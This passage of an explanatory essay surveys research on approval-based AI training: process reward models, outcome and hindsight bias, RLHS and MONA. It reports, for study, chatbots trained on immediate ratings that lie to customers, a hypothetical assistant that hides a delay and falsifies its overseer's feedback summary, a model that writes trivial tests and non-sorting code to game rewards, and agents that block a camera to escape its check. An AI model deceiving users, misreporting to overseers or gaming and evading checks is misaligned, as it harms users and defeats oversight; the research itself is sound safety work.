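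Later that year, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling in *Math-Shepherd* by changing what the label meant. They defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer" and had a model finish the solution from each step several times. In the version they used for training, a step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. They checked 160 steps by hand, and 86 percent of the automatic labels matched the human ones when the model made four attempts per step.

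More attempts made the match worse. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of recovering from a certain mistake. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34 percent with four attempts and 57 percent with eight, so the mistake is more likely to count as a good step with eight.

### What graders learn from each label

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that success rates and correctness labels measure different things, so it matters which one developers use. In their view, a process reward model should judge whether the present step is correct, but training it on success rates teaches it to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

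Graders trained on three sets of labels each took two tests. In one, the grader had to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. In the other, it had to choose the best of eight solutions, and it succeeded if that solution had the right answer.

| Source of the training labels | Number of samples | Score for finding errors | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
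| Success rate of completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge checking each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People checking each step | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The score for finding errors combines the share of flawed solutions in which the grader located the first error with the share of correct solutions it accepted. The score is low if either share is low.

The graders rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. Labels based on success rates produced the best grader for picking right answers and the worst for finding mistakes. The graders differed much more in finding mistakes than in picking right answers, where the differences were small. Taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than any grader at picking right answers, at 66.2 percent.

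On olympiad problems, the grader trained on success rates accepted 41 percent of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the AI judge's labels accepted 97 percent. We would expect this gap if the first grader had learned to mark down steps like the difficult substitution. On grade-school problems, where a model can usually finish from a correct step, the grader trained on success rates was the best of the three at finding errors.

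Labels that predict the outcome differ most clearly from people's labels on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because a forecaster has no reason to object to these solutions. A grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error in 3.8 percent of these cases on average, compared with 38.2 percent for a grader trained on people's labels.

The wording of the question may not explain the whole difference. The AI judge was a much larger model than the graders it helped to train, which may also have made its labels better. People had also labelled different solutions from those labelled automatically. But the two sets of automatic labels covered the same solutions, so the choice of solutions can't explain the gap between those two sets.

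Developers also have to combine the two kinds of score differently. If each of three steps has an independent 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. But if the chance of reaching the right answer is 50 percent after each of three steps, multiplying the scores would wrongly give 12.5 percent instead of 50. Zhang and colleagues found that for graders trained on success rates, using only the last step's score was the best way to choose solutions, while for graders trained on correctness, it was better to multiply the scores or take the lowest. Developers can therefore check which method works best as a rough test of what a grader has learned, even if they don't know how its labels were made.

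Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight attempts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Requiring only one produced the best grader. A label made this way records only whether success is still possible, not how likely it is. They got better results by keeping only the solutions for which the completions and the AI judge pointed to the same first error. This removed about 60 percent of the data, but the resulting grader found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

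The way developers select a grader can make it more of a forecaster. Developers have mostly compared graders by how well each chooses among complete solutions, which favours graders that predict final answers. Zhang and colleagues found that four published graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines the grade for the whole solution.

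Success-rate labels have stayed popular because a computer can produce them without human help. *MM-PRM* (2025), which appeared four months after this critique, describes searching through many completions as the most effective way to produce step labels in large numbers.

### The case for scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that if the aim is the right final answer, a step should get credit for how much it raises the chance of reaching one, rather than for being correct. This change in probability is called the step's advantage. They point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a solution.

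Suppose the chance of success was 90 percent before the arithmetic slip and 10 percent before the difficult substitution. The slip lowered the chance to 75 percent and the substitution raised it to 25 percent, so their progress scores are −0.15 and 0.15. The correct step now ranks higher because the slip no longer gets credit for the good position the solution was already in. But progress is still a forecast, so a step that contains an error can score well. If the chance before the slip had been only 60 percent, perhaps because the same step also chose a good method, the step would also have scored 0.15.

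The score also depends on which model finishes the solutions. A very strong model can succeed from almost any point in a solution, so no step seems to make a difference. Setlur and colleagues found that rewarding a model according to a strong model's success rates taught it to only rephrase the question, since the strong model could still solve the problem afterwards. A very weak model fails whatever the step, so its success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad ones either. The best choice was often a model of intermediate strength, sometimes weaker than the model being trained.

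Human raters could make the same mistake as the very strong model and treat an arithmetic slip as harmless because it can be corrected later. The regret model of preferences assumes the best possible behaviour after a clip ends. A perfect mathematician would correct the slip, so under that assumption it has no regret. A rater who wants to discourage careless arithmetic has to imagine someone fallible continuing the work, or judge the arithmetic itself.

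Setlur and colleagues combined progress scores with scores for the final answer. This made reinforcement learning five to six times as efficient with its training samples as using final answers alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6 percent. The combination also worked better than plain success rates when a model searched for solutions step by step. These results show that a good forecast can be a useful training signal, but not that it finds faulty reasoning better than a person checking the steps. Setlur and colleagues wanted right answers, rather than to find errors as Zhang and colleagues did. Someone choosing an approval question for the email assistant also has to decide whether the goal is to judge each email or to keep the client.

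### Facts and violations

In the mathematics experiments, the instruction changed whether a label involved a prediction. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared two questions that seem to require no prediction, and people still answered them differently.

The researchers wrote four simple codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants saw a picture or a comment and said whether each feature was present, without knowing about the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the participant found at least one feature. Other participants read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 items,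 and 20 people judged every item in each condition.

People who knew the code found fewer violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same verdicts. The share of participants whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5 percent of individual comments and 37.8 percent of individual meals, and for about 63 percent of the meals that people disagreed about most.

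Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the people judging violations answered differently because they knew more about the situation. They told a third group what the features were for, for example that the clothes had to suit an office or school, but this group's answers still differed significantly from those of the people judging violations. Asking three separate questions could also inflate the number of violations, because it gives a participant three chances to say yes. If each question had a 10 percent chance of a careless yes, 27 percent of innocent items would be counted as violations. But this would not explain why people who knew the code were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. It also made no significant difference whether they judged the features or the violation first.

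Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that participants gave the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding a violation could harm a dog's owner in a way that wrongly calling the dog large would not. A rater who is 60 percent sure that a dog counts as large might therefore call it large, but not find a violation if they think a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and no owner was at risk because the codes were fictional.

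If the explanation is right, a verdict can depend on what the rater expects the verdict to cause, rather than what they expect the action to cause. People who train AI systems have a similar reason to think about the effects of their labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research in which people changed their answers when they believed a learning system would use them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater might therefore reject a harmless white lie in an email because they don't want the assistant to learn to lie.

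The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's judgments of violations. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly found more violations. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. For comments, training on people's direct judgments of violations improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from switching to a larger model.

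A company might keep raters' forecasts about the client out of the verdict by asking them only for facts, such as whether the email contains a false statement, and having a program apply the rule against deception. This might also produce an assistant stricter than the raters would be if they judged the whole email.

### Telling raters how far to look

In the delivery game described earlier, people's choices between clips of a van fitted regret better than partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, researchers used the same game to test whether they could get people to judge by either measure. They tried showing people the relevant figures next to each clip, training people to use them, and changing only the question. Each experiment had a control group without the change.

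The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended standard exactly.

| Change | Intended standard | Control group | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then rating a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
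| Training, then rating a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the figures worked well even though nobody told them to use them. But this requires the researchers to know the value of every outcome, which they wouldn't for a real client. Training is more practical. Participants practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12, and those learning to judge by partial return were told to ignore how well the van might do later. In a new game with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still followed it, but training on regret made no difference. Regret was harder to calculate, and participants trained on it found it harder to concentrate.

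The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and this raised the match with partial return by about ten points. To encourage people to use regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making", but this had no significant effect. People may already have been judging the decisions, since the control group's choices matched regret almost 70 percent of the time.

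The question about outcomes requires no forecast, because the immediate outcomes are all visible in the clip. To answer the question about decision-making by regret, people have to estimate what the van could still achieve, even though the question sounds like it is about the action itself. A company therefore can't avoid forecasts just by removing the word "outcome" from its instructions.

The van's prospects still seemed to influence people's choices whichever question they answered, even the one about immediate outcomes. When the researchers added random tunnels to the game, neither of their new questions significantly improved how well people's choices matched the standard it was meant to elicit.

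People can also follow a standard that they don't fully share. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the standard they were taught at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. After such training, their choices partly reflect what the researchers taught, so they can't show how the same people would judge without instructions.

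The percentages don't measure how many people forecast, because both standards favour the same clip in many pairs. The groups were also small, with nine or ten people in each except in the experiment that displayed the figures. In the test of new questions, the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants because they had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. A company whose raters are less attentive might see smaller effects.

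Removing forecasts from the labels can make them harder to learn from. People trained to judge clips by partial return did so well, but an algorithm trained on their choices often failed to learn what the van should do. The clips rarely showed the van finishing its delivery, so the choices of people who ignored the future contained little information about the value of finishing. The algorithm learned much better after the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included successful deliveries.

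### Rubrics and AI graders

A company can specify more with a written rubric than with a single question. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a good reasoning step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before, and a reasonable way to approach the problem. The arithmetic slip is therefore a bad step no matter how often the model recovers from it. A logical step can count as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, so the difficult substitution can be a good step even if most attempts fail.

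The substitution might still get a bad mark, because graders must also mark a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify. That mark would reflect the grader's limits, not a mistake or a likely failure. The rubric also has a middle grade for correct steps that make only partial progress towards the solution. To use it, a grader needs some idea of where the solution is going, so the rubric reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it.

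Companies often instruct chatbot raters to prefer the reply that is more helpful, harmless and honest. A rater can often judge honesty by comparing the reply with the facts, but judging harmlessness usually involves predicting what someone will do with the reply. Raters also have considerable discretion. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2025 finding by Buyl and colleagues that raters interpret such principles differently. If the concealing email is helpful to the firm but dishonest, each rater must decide how much the client's likely reaction should count.

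AI graders often express their verdicts as probabilities, which makes the verdicts look like forecasts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), a step's score is the grader's estimated probability that it contains no error. A score of 0.75 means that the step is probably correct, whereas a success rate of 0.75 means that the solution will probably end well. The arithmetic slip has that success rate even though it is an error. Likewise, a rater who is 75 percent sure that an email is honest is judging the email, not making a prediction about the client.

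Some newer graders must write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model to do this when judging whether a step is correct, and to check the step against retrieved documents as well as for logic. If the written reason for rejecting an email is that the client will find out, a developer can see that the grader has made a forecast, or at least that it has learned to write as if it had. As with people, the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

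A more reliable way to exclude forecasts is to replace the grader with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses rules that a computer can test at each step, so the result is "checked rather than predicted". It contrasts this with process reward models, which are learned and can therefore misgrade steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit errors in those scores instead of reasoning better. This can happen even if the process reward model learned from labels that involved no forecasts.

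Rules of this kind are easiest to write where correctness has a precise definition. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that for agents acting in the world, it is often unclear whether an individual action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. This supports Ngo's view that approval of an agent's actions tends to become a prediction of results, but it applies to some parts of an agent's work more than others. A program could compare the delivery date in an email with the project schedule without predicting anything about the client. An email with no date would pass this check, and someone would still have to judge whether leaving the date out was dishonest.

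## Approval given before and after the result is known

The raters have so far judged the email about the delay before it is sent. A company could instead wait a week and ask them after the client has replied. They would then no longer need to predict the client's reaction, so comparing verdicts from before and after the reply is another way to test whether approval includes a prediction.

People's verdicts on a decision change when they learn how it turned out. This shouldn't happen if a verdict is only a forecast made from what the rater knew at the time. Suppose a rater approved concealing something from a client because they put the chance of discovery at 10 percent, and the client then found out. A 10 percent risk comes true one time in ten, so the decision was no worse than it had seemed. A rater with a rule against deception would have no reason to change their verdict either.

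### The operation that failed

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

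An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. If the students hadn't known the risk, a death might reasonably have made them suspect that the physician had ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey therefore told them everything the physician knew, including the 8 percent risk of death. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, students still rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when they succeeded. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, so 46 percent of the pairs got equal ratings. When the ratings differed, the success was rated higher almost five times as often as the failure.

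Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. The ratings of all four students who believed they had ignored the outcomes showed it too.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 higher if he would have lost the gamble (15.1) than if he would have won (9.3).

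The bias also affects whom people trust. In another experiment, 111 students said how willing they would be to let a classmate choose between decks of cards for both of them. After hearing that the classmate's first two choices had won, 18 became more willing and one less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants had to correctly answer a question about the 8 percent risk before they could continue.

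| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These gaps are much larger than the original ones for the same case (0.53 and 0.21), probably in part because nobody could repeat an earlier answer. Most participants also thought outcomes should count, unlike the original students. They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). Neither experiment included a version without an outcome, so we can't tell how much success raises approval and how much failure lowers it.

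Participants were given a forecast, but the result still changed their verdicts. A verdict given after the result is therefore more than a forecast based on what the decision-maker knew. People might decide that this man's risk of dying must have been higher than 8 percent, in which case their approval still depends on a forecast, although a distorted one. Or they might accept the 8 percent figure and judge the decision more harshly because he died, in which case the result affects approval directly.

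### Revising the odds

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested whether this bias explains the effect of outcomes on moral judgment. In their main story, a strawberry farmer called Ms. Russel houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood barriers on refurbishing their kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

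In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely, that Ms. Russel had less reason to expect a dry year, and that she was more negligent. The two groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations in how much they blamed her and by 1.18 in how much punishment they thought she deserved.

Kneer and Skoczeń then estimated how much of the differences in blame and punishment could be explained by participants' other answers. Views about the farmer's reasons and negligence accounted for nearly all of the difference in blame. Views about probability and negligence accounted for only about a third of the difference in punishment. This suggests that people blame the unlucky farmer because they revise their estimate of how likely the flood was, but punish her largely for the deaths. However, the calculation assumes that beliefs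 about the flood influence blame and not the reverse. Liu and Ditto's work with essays on the death penalty showed that moral views can also change predictions.

A later experiment avoids this problem by having an expert witness tell both groups that the chance of a flood had been 5 percent. The groups then no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they considered Ms. Russel. The difference in blame fell to 0.38 standard deviations and the difference in punishment to 0.63. So roughly half of each effect seems to depend on people revising their forecast, and the rest remains when they agree about the odds. However, more than half of the participants still put the chance above 5 percent. A second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection, produced much the same pattern.

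Most people do not endorse these effects when they notice them. When 84 people read both versions side by side, about four in five gave the two floods probabilities within five points of each other, and more than 60 percent blamed both farmers equally. About half still wanted to punish the unlucky farmer differently. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome reduced the difference in blame only a little, from 0.70 to 0.56. A company therefore can't assume raters will ignore a client's reply just because they wrote down a prediction first.

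Blame and punishment differ from approval of a draft, but Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, also studied wrongness and permissibility. They found that outcomes affected all four judgments when each participant saw only one case, and they too traced the effects to different beliefs about probability. Nobes (2023) found that outcomes affect blame and wrongness mainly by changing how negligent the person seems, and asks whether this is always a mistake. It may not be, since someone who doesn't know how often a river floods learns a little from seeing it flood.

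The results support the forecasting claim for acts whose only fault is the risk they leave in place. Refurbishing the kitchen is such an act, so anyone who judges Ms. Russel has to consider how likely a flood was. The email concealing the delay deceives the client whether or not the client finds out, and these experiments don't show that people's objections to deception depend on the odds of a bad outcome in the same way.

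### Customers who know what they bought

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that raters who don't know the outcome are a greater danger in training an AI system than raters who do, although psychologists usually treat knowledge of the outcome as a source of error. A chatbot's advice helps or harms people through what they do next, so a user who rates the conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how their decision will work out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for making users optimistic, even if the optimism leads them to choose badly.

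Liang and colleagues define two values that a rating could reflect. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit that a world model predicts, where the world model is a separate predictor of consequences that does not rely on what the chatbot told the user.

The main test is set in an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, and only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a product with the feature is worth the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so at most 1.

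Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing, which has a value of 0. A dishonest one makes the customer 90 percent confident that the cheapest television is suitable. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Immediate feedback therefore favours the lie by 0.8, while feedback after the purchase favours honesty by 1.

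Letting real customers make bad purchases would be expensive and unfair to them, so Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences. They used a large language model to play a customer who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The model then simulated the result of the purchase, such as whether the television had the required resolution. It judged which of two shops had given better service only after this step, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these comparisons. They call this method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

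A chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions had an average value of −0.71, which means at least 71 percent of them bought something unsuitable. When the rater first learned whether the purchased product was suitable, training produced a chatbot whose customers' decisions averaged 0.18. The average was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own smaller, less accurate model simulated the consequences. This fits the argument, because a world model can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, as long as the chatbot's claims don't cause them.

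In one study, 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots and rated it. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and they could return it. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
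| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell from the conversation which chatbot was serving them better. The first chatbot's rating fell by more than a point once they found out, so the earlier ratings must have depended on false beliefs.

Those beliefs were mostly about the product, however, and a television's resolution is already fixed when the chatbot describes it. A rater with the specifications could have caught the lie without predicting anything. Learning the result would also change the rating of someone who cares only about honesty, because it reveals that the chatbot lied. The scale for the simulated customers' satisfaction ratings mentions misleading or incorrect information. The experiments show that immediate approval can rest on beliefs the chatbot has manipulated, but they don't separate beliefs about the future from beliefs about what the chatbot has just done. The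 rater of the concealing email already knows about the delay, so the client's reply would tell them only about the future.

Hindsight also helps only when the rater learns the relevant facts. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which was suitable, and had no way of finding out about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this training may still encourage a chatbot to hide information that the rater will never see.

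The largest possible error from ignoring later consequences is provably multiplied by the discount factor γ for each further step the rater sees. At γ = 0.9, it takes about seven steps to halve the error. If clients usually discover a concealed delay months later, a rater gains little by waiting one week.

### Good results from plans nobody understood

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. A rater who had to approve or reject each move as it was played would probably have rejected this one, while a rater who waited until the game ended could have rewarded it.

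Farquhar and colleagues accept that immediate approval would lose such moves, but they see this loss as necessary for safety. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Few other tasks have such an exact measure of success. If an agent running a business gets excellent figures from a plan that nobody understands, the plan may be brilliant, or it may have made the figures misleading. A rater who approves because of the figures will reinforce the plan either way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that approval should not depend on the observed consequences of an agent's actions. In one experiment, they found that when it does, multi-step reward hacking can return despite myopic training.

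RLHS falls between approval given before the result is known and approval given after, because the rater sees simulated consequences. The simulation is still a forecast, but a world model makes it instead of the rater. It can correct a rater whom the chatbot has fooled, but it can't reveal the merits of a plan that neither the rater nor the world model understands. Compared with judging real results, this method loses some of the advantage but also avoids some of the danger.

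### Waiting for the whole sequence

In a discussion with Ngo, Shah suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then approve or reject each one separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the training is still myopic but the supervisor knows what happened next when scoring each action.

An action is much easier for a supervisor to judge once its result is known. Ngo's examples are judging a speech after seeing the audience's reaction, and judging a business idea after someone has tried it. Later events can also expose manipulation. If an agent abandons a plan as soon as its supervisor starts paying closer attention, the supervisor has reason to suspect the original plan.

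But waiting also gives the agent time to manipulate the supervisor. Suppose a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that everything has gone wonderfully. The supervisor then gives every action in the series a high score, and training reinforces them all. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done the same by passing the final reward back to the earlier actions. Here the supervisor passes it back, so setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't prevent this. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should evaluate the agent's actions before it has taken that many. Ngo thought even this would not be enough, because of cases like the novel full of propaganda.

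### Before or after the client replies

For the concealing email, waiting for the result can correct the rater's mistake or create a new one. Suppose the rater scores results as before, with γ = 0.9, so the honest email gets 4.6, and the true chance of discovery is one in two. The assistant may attach a plausible progress report, which reassures the rater but not the client. It may also write the rater's weekly summary of client feedback and falsely report that this client is happy.

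| When the rater scores the concealing email | What the rater believes about discovery | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before it goes out | One chance in two | 3.0 |
| Before it goes out, with the progress report | One chance in ten | 5.9 |
| After reading the client's reply | The client found out, or didn't | −0.6 or 6.6 |
| After reading the assistant's summary | The client didn't find out | 6.6 |

The progress report sways a rater who has to predict the outcome, but not one who reads the replies, because the scores of −0.6 and 6.6 still average 3.0, and over many emails training will favour honesty. Liang and colleagues want this advantage from hindsight.

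The email scores 6.6 only because the rater sees the false summary before scoring it. An assistant trained on each action immediately after taking it could still learn to write pleasing summaries, but they would no longer help it get approval for deception from the week before.

Outcome bias matters less in training than it does for a physician on trial. Judging a physician by one death is unfair, but training uses thousands of similar emails, so luck tends to average out. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about a deck of cards in unknown proportions, where each draw gives information about the next. But averaging works only if the scores reflect how good or bad each result was. If raters give a thumbs up whenever a client seems content, a lie that loses the account one time in ten gets 90 percent approval, while an honest email that briefly annoys one client in five gets 80 percent.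 Training on these ratings would favour the lie, however much a lost account costs.

The company could prevent the false summary by sending clients' replies straight to the rater. But the assistant could still learn to deceive clients so well that they never found out. Every reply would then be friendly and every concealing email would score 6.6, so a rater who judged by results would approve more confidently after seeing the reply than before.

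## What a hidden forecast does to one-step training

A developer can rarely tell from approval scores whether the raters were looking ahead. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) addresses this by openly asking the overseer to estimate how each action will help later. Training uses no other information about the future. Shah, who had defended approval against Ngo in 2020, is the MONA paper's senior author.

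### The forecast as a separate term

An agent trained with MONA learns to choose the action with the highest total of

immediate reward + approval.

For the emails about the delay, the immediate reward is the client's contentment this week. A rater who forecasts accurately, with γ = 0.9, adds approval equal to 0.9 times next week's average reward:

| This week's email | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
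|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the delay | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Conceals the delay | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

The totals are the Q-values calculated earlier. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval always equals the return an action would bring when followed by the best possible behaviour, the myopic agent behaves optimally. If approval instead equals the return a particular expert would get by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, because it compares every available action by this standard instead of copying the expert's choice, as an imitator would. Both proofs assume the estimates are correct.

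In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "foresight-via-reward", where a person raises the score of an action that seems useful for the future, from "foresight-via-optimization", where the algorithm adds up the rewards that actually follow. MONA keeps only foresight-via-reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only plans that somebody expected to work.

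A forecast that the developers don't know about can distort the total. Suppose they ask one rater how content the client will be this week and another about later prospects, but the first rater also considers next week. The total then counts next week twice, and concealment beats honesty only if the chance of discovery is below about 14 percent, compared with 28 percent before. Developers can avoid this by asking for one overall score, which MONA allows.

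### What the agent can still influence

The theorem about control incentives comes from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the diagram, this week's email affects the client, whose reaction affects both this week's scores and what happens next week. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score it is trained to maximise. In ordinary training, next week's reward is one of those scores, so a path runs through everything that happens to the client in between. Under MONA, only this week's reward and approval count. The email still affects the client next week, but nothing that happens then leads to a score that counts.

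If the overseer read the client's reply before scoring the email, the reply would affect the approval, so the agent would have an incentive to control the reply.

The theorem is true however the rater reaches a verdict, but the rater's method determines how the agent can raise its score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if the rater predicts the action's outcome, the agent still has an incentive to make the rater think the action will turn out well, as the misleading progress report does.

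Myopic training does remove the incentive to influence the rater's later forecasts. Suppose the assistant could add a line to this week's email that makes clients seem unobservant. The line is irrelevant this week and lowers the email's score by 0.1 points. Next week, it leads the rater to put the chance of discovery at one in ten, so a concealing email scores 5.9. Without the line, the best available score would have been 4.6. An assistant trained on the sum of its scores learns to write the line, because it loses 0.1 points this week and gains 1.3 the next. An assistant trained with MONA has no incentive to write it, because the line only lowers the score it is trained on.

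Farquhar and colleagues therefore present MONA as a way to turn multi-step reward hacking into the easier problem of single-step reward hacking. They argue that a single action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, and that designers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. This practical argument is weaker for forecasts than for most other judgments, because a rater can check a draft's claims about the project today but must wait until next week to check a claim about the client's reaction.

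### Tests that were too easy

In the test-writing experiment described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A separate copy of the model graded each set of ten tests from 0 to 1. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each kind of training ten times.

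After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. This program passed all ten tests and scored 0.016 points higher than one that sorted the list, because it was eight characters shorter. Later in training, the model's programs returned a fixed answer.

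The model trained with MONA received the same scores for the same behaviour, but it wrote a program that sorted the list. Although it earned less total reward, it did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen. Both models tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. This result also shows that scoring every step isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacking if the algorithm still passes later scores back to earlier steps.

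The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

The grades for the tests also involved little forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues count them as approval with foresight, because tests matter only for the program that comes later. But the grader was told to check only whether each test used a valid input and gave the correct output. The grader didn't have to predict anything about the program, since the researchers had already made the forecast when they decided that correct tests would be useful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that myopic training can work with rule-based approval, but it doesn't test what happens when the rater looks ahead.

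### A box in front of the camera

Approval was an explicit forecast in another experiment, called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares containing two boxes and a hole. It is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, the round continues, and it can push both boxes into the hole for almost 2 points.

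Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best result an agent could still get from each position by doing the job as intended, and used this as the approval. With these perfect forecasts, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box and stopped. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the forecasts. The larger the errors, the more often the one-step agent failed to do the job, and the further ahead an agent had to look to succeed. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. Agents without any approval had to look further ahead to do the job at all, but they were less likely to block the camera than agents with very noisy approval. The errors in that approval had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as much as the whole job was worth.

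In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely look. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

These results suggest that MONA can tolerate a careless rater, but they don't show that it can tolerate one the agent can mislead. A careless rater's random errors affect good and bad actions alike, while a misleading progress report raises the score of the email it is attached to.

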